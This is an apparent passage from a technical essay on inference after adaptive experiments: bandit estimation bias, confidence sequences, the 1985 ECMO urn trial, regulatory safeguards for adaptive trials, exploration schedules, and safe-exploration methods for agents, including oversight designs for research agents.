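Han's simulated percentiles for two tied options imply that an ordinary 95% interval would contain the truth only about 90% of the time. The errors lean downwards, so a correct interval should reach further up, from 1.90 standard errors below the estimate to 2.57 above it. (The formula printed in the paper has these two distances the wrong way round.)

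Upper-confidence rules behave more predictably, but their estimates still lean downwards when options tie. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculate by how much. If the rule adds a bonus of *f*/√*n* to the average of an option it has tried *n* times, and *k* options tie for best, each tied option's average is too low by about

(1 − 1/*k*) × σ/*f*

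standard errors, where σ is the standard deviation of its payoffs. In a standard version of the rule, *f* = √(2 ln *T*) after *T* steps, which grows very slowly. With three tied options, a test of whether one of them falls below a given standard should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues' formula puts the rate at 6.8% after 1,000 steps and 6.6% after 10,000.

Inverse-probability weighting can't correct this bias, because the rule is deterministic and chooses a given option at each step with probability 0 or 1. The analyst can instead subtract the calculated bias. Two-sided intervals need no correction to a first approximation, because their extra misses on one side are offset by fewer misses on the other.

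An experimenter can also change the agent's rule to make the later analysis easier. In *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025), a modified rule draws from a wider range of plausible payoffs. Over 10,000 simulated trials with this rule, ordinary confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Han notes that the modified rule makes the agent choose worse options more often.

### Intervals that stay valid whenever the agent stops

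A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each number of results, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance only when the number of results is fixed in advance. Someone who recalculates an ordinary interval after every result and stops when it excludes some value has many chances to be misled.

One simple version applies to results between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound in probability, limits the chance that an average of *n* independent results is far from the truth. If the analyst allows a total error rate of α and spends α/(*n*(*n* + 1)) of it on the *n*th interval, the spending adds up to α over an endless series. The interval then extends on each side of the average by

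√(ln(2*n*(*n* + 1)/α) / (2*n*))

After 100 results with α = 0.05, this margin is 0.25, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary interval around a success rate of 50%. Statisticians have found narrower sequences, but all of them are wider than an ordinary interval because they must be valid at every point.

*Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) explains why this also solves the problem of adaptive choice. The results from one option, taken in order, are ordinary independent draws, and only the number of draws depends on what the agent saw. An interval that is valid for every number of draws is therefore valid for whatever number the agent collected. The analyst doesn't need sampling probabilities, and the agent may follow any rule, including a greedy one.

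For the agent that queried the maintenance database once and gave up, the formula gives a margin of 1.48 around its observed success rate of 0. The interval therefore covers everything from 0% to 100%, which correctly reflects how little one failed query shows. The agent would need six failures in a row before the interval excluded the database's true rate of 80%. If the agent had been required to include such an interval in its notes, it would have written "no conclusion yet" instead of "the database is useless".

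Hadad and colleagues found that confidence sequences were often wider than adaptively weighted intervals and contained the true value more often than their stated confidence level. They recommend choosing between the two methods based on what the analyst knows. Weighting requires known sampling probabilities and a fixed end date, while a confidence sequence requires a limit on how variable the results can be, such as a known range.

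### Rerunning the agent's rule

If analysts can run the agent's rule for choosing observations on a computer, they can find out what errors it produces. To test whether an option's true success rate could be 60%, they simulate the whole experiment many times with that rate. If the observed average is unusually high or low compared with the simulated averages, they reject 60%. They repeat the test for other rates, and the rates they don't reject make up the confidence interval.

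But the simulation also needs success rates for the other options, which nobody knows. Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, show that using the estimated rates can produce too many false alarms. They instead set the other options' rates somewhat too high, and prove that this controls the error rate in long experiments for many common rules for choosing options. Their intervals were up to 50% narrower than those from existing methods. The rule may have a zero chance of choosing an option at some steps, but it must keep returning to every option as the experiment goes on. A greedy agent that has permanently dropped the database does not meet this condition.

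Simulation can also estimate how well the agent would do if someone ran it again. One run isn't enough to show this. If one run in ten gets stuck on a poor option, a good result may only mean that this run was among the other nine. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) estimates each option's payoffs from the data, runs the agent repeatedly in a simulated version of the task, and widens the resulting interval to allow for errors in the estimated payoffs. The agent being evaluated can be a black box, as long as it can run in the simulation. But the method needs a finite list of options, and the rule that originally collected the data must be known and must have explored enough.

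### The ECMO trial

Medicine has long experience with adaptive experiments, where patients can die if a conclusion is wrong or comes too slowly. Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a famous example in 1985. It compared conventional treatment for newborns with severe respiratory failure to extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood. The researchers expected most of these newborns to die under conventional treatment.

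To limit the number of infants on the worse treatment, the researchers used an urn that started with one ball for each treatment. They drew a ball to choose an infant's treatment and put it back. If the infant survived, they added a ball for the same treatment, and if the infant died, they added one for the other. The first infant received ECMO and survived. The second had a 1 in 3 chance of being assigned conventional treatment, received it, and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, and the next ten infants all received ECMO and survived.

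In the trial, all eleven infants given ECMO survived, and the one infant given conventional treatment died. Statisticians disagreed about how strong this evidence was. Suppose the treatments made no difference, so that the same eleven infants would have survived on either. The chance of a result this favourable to ECMO then depends on what the result is compared with.

| Comparison | Chance |
|---|---|
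| Pick one of the twelve infants at random for conventional treatment: it is the one who died | 8.3% |
| Rerun the urn: all eleven survivors receive ECMO | 5.1% |
| Rerun the urn and keep only runs with one infant on conventional treatment: it is the one who died | 62% |

The 5.1% is the sum of two probabilities. The urn produces the actual assignments with probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/13 = 1/26, where 3/13 is the chance that the last ten infants all receive ECMO. It assigns all twelve infants to ECMO with probability 1/78. The sum is 4/78.

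The 62% is so much higher because a death changes which treatment later infants are likely to receive. If the second infant had died on ECMO, the urn would have gained a conventional ball, and several later infants would probably have received conventional treatment. So in most runs where only one infant receives conventional treatment, that infant is the one who died, even if the treatments are equally good. In 1990 the statistician Colin Begg used this trial to show how much the answer depends on the comparison.

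Rerunning the urn without that restriction seems the better test, because the lopsided assignment is itself part of the evidence. But either way, only one infant received conventional treatment, and even a treatment that saved 95% of infants would lose the first one 5% of the time.

Researchers in Boston later randomised infants until four of the ten on conventional treatment had died. All nine on ECMO had survived, and the researchers then gave ECMO to everyone. A British trial published in 1996 split 185 infants almost equally between the two treatments. Of these, 30 of the 93 assigned to ECMO died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional treatment. The Michigan trial had favoured the better treatment, but it produced too little data on the alternative to convince many doctors, so later trials had to collect those data.

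### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on adaptive trials in 2019. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree common standards, published a draft guideline, E20, for consultation in June 2025. Both documents allow a trial to change as results come in, for example by stopping early, dropping a treatment or assigning more patients to the one that is doing better. The documents share three main safeguards.

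Researchers must fix the rules for any change in advance. A trial may drop a dose that performs badly, but only if the researchers have specified in the plan when they will look at the data and what result will lead them to drop it. Without such a plan, nobody could rerun the rule as in the urn calculation.

The researchers must also limit the chance of a false conclusion over the whole trial. If they test at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end, a useless treatment has about an 8% chance of passing at least one test. Testing at about 2.9% each time brings the total back to 5%. For designs too complicated for a formula, the FDA accepts simulations as evidence of the error rate.

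The people running the trial should not see the comparative results while it is under way, because doctors who knew which treatment was ahead might enrol different patients or judge outcomes differently. Instead, an independent committee looks at the results and applies the rules.

Trial statisticians also use the weighting methods. *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials* covers trials where patients may receive several treatments in turn, and the chance of getting each one depends on earlier patients' results. It warns that the usual weighted estimates assume patients are independent, and it adds weights chosen to make the errors follow a bell curve.

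### Agents that invent their own options

A trial compares a few treatments that researchers named beforehand, but a research agent may invent a method in response to earlier failures, so some of these safeguards can't be used.

| Safeguard | Needs a fixed list of options? | What it needs to know about the agent's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability or adaptive weighting | In practice, yes | The probability of each choice, always above zero |
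| Rerunning the rule in simulation | Yes | A rule that can run on simulated results |
| Confidence sequences | No | Only which results came from which option |
| Results hidden from the agent | No | Nothing |
| Criteria written in advance | No | Nothing |
| An independent committee | No | Nothing |

Weighting is difficult even when a language-model agent chooses from a fixed list, because an overseer who estimates the probability of each choice by rerunning the agent can't measure small probabilities precisely. If the agent would choose a database on the list 1% of the time and the overseer estimates 2%, the database's results will get half the weight they should. The probability isn't even defined for a method the agent hasn't thought of yet.

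A language model can run in a simulated task, but the simulation would have to produce a realistic result for whatever the agent decided to try. That is feasible when the agent chooses among five known options, but not when it does open-ended research.

Confidence sequences work better when the agent keeps inventing methods. The analyst can start a new sequence for each method, but has to allow for the growing number of them. With 100 sequences at 95%, up to five could be wrong on average. One solution is to give the *k*th method an error rate of 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)), so that the total stays below 5% however many methods the agent invents. The margin grows only slightly for later methods. After 100 results, it is 0.26 for the first method and 0.30 for the tenth.

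If the agent changes a method partway through, for example by rewriting a prompt or fixing a bug after ten failures, later results come from a different method and need a new sequence. The result that first inspired a method shouldn't count towards that method's sequence.

Hiding some results from the agent is simpler still. Nie and colleagues tested a version of this, using separate held-out data to estimate the averages. An overseer could, for example, run every test twice and show the agent only one of the results. The agent's choices can't depend on results it has never seen, so the average of the hidden results is unbiased, even for the method the agent picked as best. The overseer must run twice as many tests, and the two runs must be independent, with no shared bug or sample.

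Written criteria and an independent committee need no probabilities, but they require people to divide the work. In a drug trial, the researchers who treat patients, the committee that sees the interim results and the regulator that judges the outcome are separate. A research agent often fills all three roles. To copy the medical arrangement, an overseer could let the agent propose new methods freely but have a separate system run the final tests, withhold the results from the agent until the end and apply the preregistered criteria.

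## How much exploration is enough, and what does it cost?

An agent has explored enough when it has tested each important option enough times to compare it with its favourite. If tests use few resources and can be reversed, the agent usually loses far less by exploring this much than by permanently ignoring a better option. If a test can do permanent harm, no rule can guarantee that the agent will both learn everything and stay safe.

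### The cost of a fixed rate

The simplest rule makes the agent try a neglected option at a fixed rate, such as once in 100 decisions. If that option's reward is 0.1 lower than the favourite's, exploring reduces the average reward by 0.001 per decision. If it is 0.1 higher, an agent that never explores keeps losing 0.1 per decision. An agent that explores and then switches recovers 0.099 of this, because it still uses one decision in 100 to try its old favourite. Over a long enough run, exploring is worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that the neglected option is better.

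A single trial of the neglected option gives little evidence, so the agent has to keep exploring for a long time. If it tries that option in 1% of its decisions, it needs 20,000 decisions to collect the 200 trials required to tell a 60% success rate from 50%. If the neglected option is the better one, the agent will have about 2,000 fewer successes over that period than if it had always chosen that option.

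If the option is worse, running the 200 trials straight away loses only 20 successes. With 10,000 decisions left, the trials are worthwhile if the chance that the option is better exceeds about 2.4%. With 1,000 left, that chance must exceed about 19%, because the agent has fewer decisions in which to use what it learns.

The fixed rate is better at catching changes. If someone repairs a broken database, an agent that queries it 1% of the time has a 50% chance of querying it within 69 decisions. As long as payoffs stay the same, a fixed rate also guarantees that the agent's estimate for every option converges to the truth. But the agent has to keep exploring forever, which means sometimes choosing options it expects to be worse. Audit samples work the same way, except that an overseer chooses what to check.

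### Why the total matters

An agent can save money by exploring less as it learns more, but if it cuts back too fast, a mistake can become permanent. Let ε_*t* be the chance of a forced look at step *t*. The expected number of forced looks is the sum of the ε_*t*. If the sum is finite, forced looks eventually stop with probability one. If it is infinite and the agent decides independently at each step, they continue forever with probability one. These two results are the Borel–Cantelli lemmas.

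With ε_*t* = 1/*t*², the sum is π²/6, or about 1.64 looks in an endless run. The chance of no further look after step *n* is

(1 − 1/(*n* + 1)²) × (1 − 1/(*n* + 2)²) × … = *n*/(*n* + 1)

so after 100 steps it is 99% certain that the agent will never be made to look again. With ε_*t* = 1/*t*, the chance of no look between step *n* and a later step *N* is *n*/*N*, which shrinks towards zero as the run goes on.

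The table compares four schedules for an option that pays 0.1 less than the favourite.

| Chance of a look at step *t* | Looks in 1,000 decisions | Looks in a million | Cost over a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 20/*t* (100% for the first 20 steps) | 98 | 236 | 24 |
| 1/*t* | 7 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 1/*t*² | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The guarantee requires the exploration rates to sum to infinity, but that isn't enough in practice. With a rate of 1/*t*, the agent never stops looking, but it looks only 14 times in a million decisions, which is too few to detect a difference of 0.1. A rate of 20/*t* gives more than 200 looks, with about a fortieth of the loss from the fixed rate. However, an agent with a declining rate is slow to notice changes. If someone repairs the database at step 10,000, an agent with a rate of 1/*t* has only an even chance of trying it by step 20,000.

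Even an exploration rate of 1/*t* can fail if the chance to learn comes up rarely. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that an agent exploring at this rate may miss something that is visible only at ever longer intervals. Suppose it is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The exploration rates at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1, so the agent eventually stops exploring at those steps, although it keeps exploring at others.

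Pricing software shows what can happen when exploration ends. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, study competing firms whose software estimates the long-run value of each price, given what all the firms charged last time. In each period it revises only the estimate for the price it has just charged. Chica and colleagues prove that if the rates of random pricing have a finite sum, experiments end with probability one. The firms then stay at a high price forever if two conditions hold at that point:

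- The high price has the highest estimated value, both after the last prices charged and after a period in which every firm charges the high price.
- No other price has an estimated value above what a firm would earn by charging the high price forever.

Neither condition requires the high price to actually be a firm's best choice. Undercutting its rivals might earn a firm more, but the software never tries it again, so it never corrects its estimate.

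Chica and colleagues also show that firms can reach this point by chance in a version of the model where experiments stop at a deadline. All estimates start at zero, and every firm happens to charge the high price throughout the experiments. The estimate for undercutting stays at zero, so no firm learns that undercutting is profitable. The proof establishes only that this can happen. With two firms and ten prices, its lower bound on the probability is at most 1 in 10,000, though that bound counts only one of the ways to get stuck. The firms can also get stuck at the competitive price if it earns them a profit, so ending exploration preserves whatever they have learned by then, whether or not it is correct.

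### Choosing where to look

Forcing an agent to explore at random is wasteful because the agent is as likely to pick an option it has tried a thousand times as one it has tried once. Other rules direct the agent to options it is uncertain about.

*Optimism* means treating a little-tried option as if it were about as good as it could plausibly be. The standard upper-confidence bonus does this. It grows while an option goes untried, so the agent eventually tries every option again. If average payoffs are fixed and results stay within a known range, the total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions.

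No rule can do much better on all such problems. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any rule that performs well on every bandit problem of this kind must keep trying the worse options at a minimum rate. If the best option succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, such a rule must try the worse one at least about 49 × ln *T* times over a long run of *T* decisions. That is around 680 tries in a million decisions, and about 68 fewer successes than always choosing the better option. Language models often fail to explore even when told how, so it is safer to have ordinary software apply the rule.

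Thompson sampling has similar guarantees on these problems, and it also works in much less orderly worlds. Cohen and colleagues describe a version that samples a complete hypothesis about the world, acts on it for a while and then samples again. If the true hypothesis starts with a probability above zero, the agent keeps sampling it from time to time. When the agent samples a false hypothesis that predicts something better, it acts on that prediction and discovers the error. On average over time, its expected reward approaches the best it could get from its current position. The guarantee covers every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, but it sets no limit on how long this takes.

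A third approach is to choose the test that the agent expects to change its beliefs most. The usual measure is *expected information gain*, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agent's current beliefs to its beliefs after the test. Suppose the agent with the maintenance database starts out thinking every success rate is equally likely. After one failed query, a second would yield about 0.20 bits on average. After 100 web searches, half of them successful, another search would yield about 0.007 bits. The agent would therefore query the database again, because it still knows little about the database's success rate.

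Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Inq that explores more often when it expects to learn more. If its starting beliefs contain finite uncertainty, there is only so much to learn, so exploration fades as its knowledge becomes accurate. With ordinary discounting of future rewards, Inq's expected reward approaches the best available from its position, not just on average over time. But Inq can only calculate what a test would teach it about explanations it already considers, so if the true explanation is missing, the test it rates most informative may be the wrong one to run.

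### Random experiments in a model of science

In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman tested what happens when agents use their theories to choose experiments. They simulated groups of five or ten scientists studying an artificial world. Each observation in that world had 20 or 100 measurable properties and fell into one of 2, 10 or 30 clusters. An agent ran an experiment by setting one property and observing some or all of the others. Its theory was a small neural network that compressed each observation into three or six numbers and then approximately reconstructed the observation from them.

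Each group collected 300 observations. The researchers ran 9,060 simulations and measured how badly the theories reconstructed the agents' own data and a fresh sample of 10,000 observations from the whole world. The table shows the average error compared with that of agents that chose experiments at random, so a positive number means a worse theory.

| Strategy | Where the agent experiments next | Error on its own data | Error on the whole world |
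|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Anywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty | Far from all its earlier observations | +158 | +262 |
| Falsification | Near a result its theory explains badly | −276 | +657 |
| Disagreement | Near a result that divides two agents' theories | −405 | +667 |
| Confirmation | Near a result its theory explains well | −433 | +1,228 |

Agents trying to confirm their theories collected observations that were easy to explain, so they had the lowest error on their own data but the highest on the whole world. Agents trying to falsify their theories stayed close to earlier results, so they too collected less varied data. Novelty-seekers collected varied data, but much of it was unusual. Two mixed strategies also did worse than random choice.

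The ranking was the same when agents started with theories trained on up to 100 random observations each. Random choice also did at least as well as novelty-seeking early on, and did better after a group had collected 40 to 60 observations.

Under all the other strategies, each agent began with ten random observations and chose at random 10% of the time after that. This wasn't enough for them to catch up within 300 observations. The agents also gave every observation equal weight when fitting their theories, so weighting the random ones more heavily might have helped.

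The model doesn't show that scientists should choose experiments at random, because its experiments all require the same resources and none does any harm. Its agents also already know which properties they can set and over what range. Dubova and colleagues acknowledge that real theories help scientists decide what to measure, and that some theory-driven experiments may be easier or faster.

The scoring also favours random choice, because it rewards a theory for describing the whole world. An agent looking for one excellent protein among 160,000 variants, most of which don't work, would waste most of its experiments if it chose at random. The model also uses a narrow version of falsification, in which agents return to results their theories already explain badly instead of making a bold new prediction. Still, the simulations show that testing a theory where it has already failed can't replace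 observing places the theory would never have led the agent to look.

### When exploration can't be undone

Guarantees for exploration often assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and consider an agent that is guaranteed to end up doing as well as possible in every computable world. They prove that for any event, including the agent's own destruction, either the event happens or the agent eventually loses any real chance of bringing it about.

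The proof has two steps. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action a thousand times without success. There is a possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which one more try would bring the highest reward forever. An agent guaranteed to do well in every world must do well in that one too, so it must keep trying. Now suppose some course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time. The agent's chance of surviving 100 tries is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 500 is under 1%. If it never stops trying, it is certain to be destroyed. It can avoid this only if it loses the opportunity to try. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have the means to destroy itself.

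The theorem assumes that the true world doesn't already offer near-perfect rewards forever, since an agent receiving them would have no reason to keep searching. According to the paper, the conclusion applies to all existing agents with this guarantee even without that assumption.

The sum of the exploration rates also determines how dangerous exploration is. Suppose each exploratory observation carries a 1% chance of ruin. With an exploration rate of 1/*t*², the total chance of ruin never exceeds about 1.6%, but a mistaken belief can last forever. With a rate of 1/*t*, ruin is eventually certain, but its chance is only 13% after a million decisions and doesn't reach 50% until about 10³⁰. With a fixed rate of 1%, it reaches 50% after about 6,900 decisions. The word "eventually" in the theorem can therefore mean thousands of decisions or more than any agent will make.

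Exploration rules also differ in how they treat a feared disaster. The agent with the dogmatic prior is 99% sure that leaving its routine means permanent ruin, so it may never leave. An agent with the same beliefs that uses Thompson sampling draws a world where leaving is harmless about once in 100 draws, and then acts as if that world were real. This frees the agent if its fear was false and ruins it if the fear was justified. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when the risk is no longer worth taking.

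### Safer ways to explore

In *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) propose that a bank learn about the people it would normally reject by randomly approving some applicants whose credit scores fall between a floor and its cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 620 and the bank believes that the typical unqualified applicant scores 580. It sets the floor so that, if that belief is right, half of the unqualified applicants between the floor and 620 will score below 580. With a symmetrical distribution, the floor is 540. If most of the people in this range who default score above 580, the bank raises its estimate and recalculates the cut-off and the floor.

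Yang and colleagues prove that a bank that never explores ends up overestimating applicants' typical scores, which can make its cut-off too high. Exploring without a floor corrects this, and so does exploring with one, under these conditions:

- The scores of qualified and unqualified applicants each have a single peak, and the bank is wrong about only one number in each distribution.
- The chance of exploring always stays above zero.
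- The cut-off stays between the bank's estimates of the typical unqualified and qualified scores.

The bank can leave out everyone below the floor because it assumes it knows the shape of the distribution there. If people with very low scores included a separate group of reliable borrowers who had no credit history, the bank would never find them. Yang and colleagues also suggest offering small loans as a cheaper test. Someone may repay a small loan and default on a large one, so these loans give less reliable information and the bank may learn more slowly.

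*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far an agent can depart from a policy known to be safe when it adopts a new one that may perform better. The limit caps how many times more often the agent may take an action than the safe policy would. With a limit of 5, an action that the safe policy takes 1% of the time can rise to about 5%. The user sets an acceptable level of risk, and the method uses data from the safe policy to find a limit that keeps the expected risk within that level. In experiments on designing biological sequences, moderate limits sometimes improved results because the agent wasted fewer tests on designs that couldn't work.

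The guarantee covers average risk in an environment that doesn't change. A 5% tolerance may be fine for failed protein designs, but not for explosions. If the safe policy never takes an action, multiplying that action's probability by five leaves it at zero. An agent whose trusted policy avoids the maintenance database would go on avoiding it, so this method can preserve a self-confirming loop as well as prevent harm.

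Cohen and colleagues' agent Mentee lets a mentor, such as a human expert, choose its actions when it expects to learn a lot from watching. Otherwise it takes the action it expects to work best. They prove that Mentee defers to the mentor less and less often and eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The proof requires the agent's starting beliefs to include both the true world and the mentor's actual way of choosing actions, with finite uncertainty about each.

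Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps and earned more than the mentor. It also earned more than Inq and an agent using Thompson sampling, which both explored until they fell into traps.

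A random mentor who avoids traps is an unusually good guide, because Mentee sees a wide range of safe actions. An expert with fixed habits would show it a much narrower range, and if the expert also believed that the database was useless, Mentee might never learn otherwise. Cohen and colleagues add that only Mentee's exploration is safe. The agent could still generalise wrongly from what it has seen and fall into a trap when it acts on its own estimate of what is best.

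In simulation, an agent can crash a car as often as it needs to, but it learns only what the simulator gets right. If the people who built a simulated maintenance database shared the agent's mistaken belief that the real one was empty, a thousand simulated queries would confirm the mistake. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, singles out transfer from simulation to reality, among other problems, for particular attention.

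Engineers can also set up a real-world test so that any harm it causes is recoverable. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents who arrange a child's surroundings so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. If the agent's note warned that querying the database could shut down the factory, an engineer could copy the real records to a separate machine and let the agent query those. The agent would find out whether the database answers its questions, and the factory would keep running even if the warning were true.
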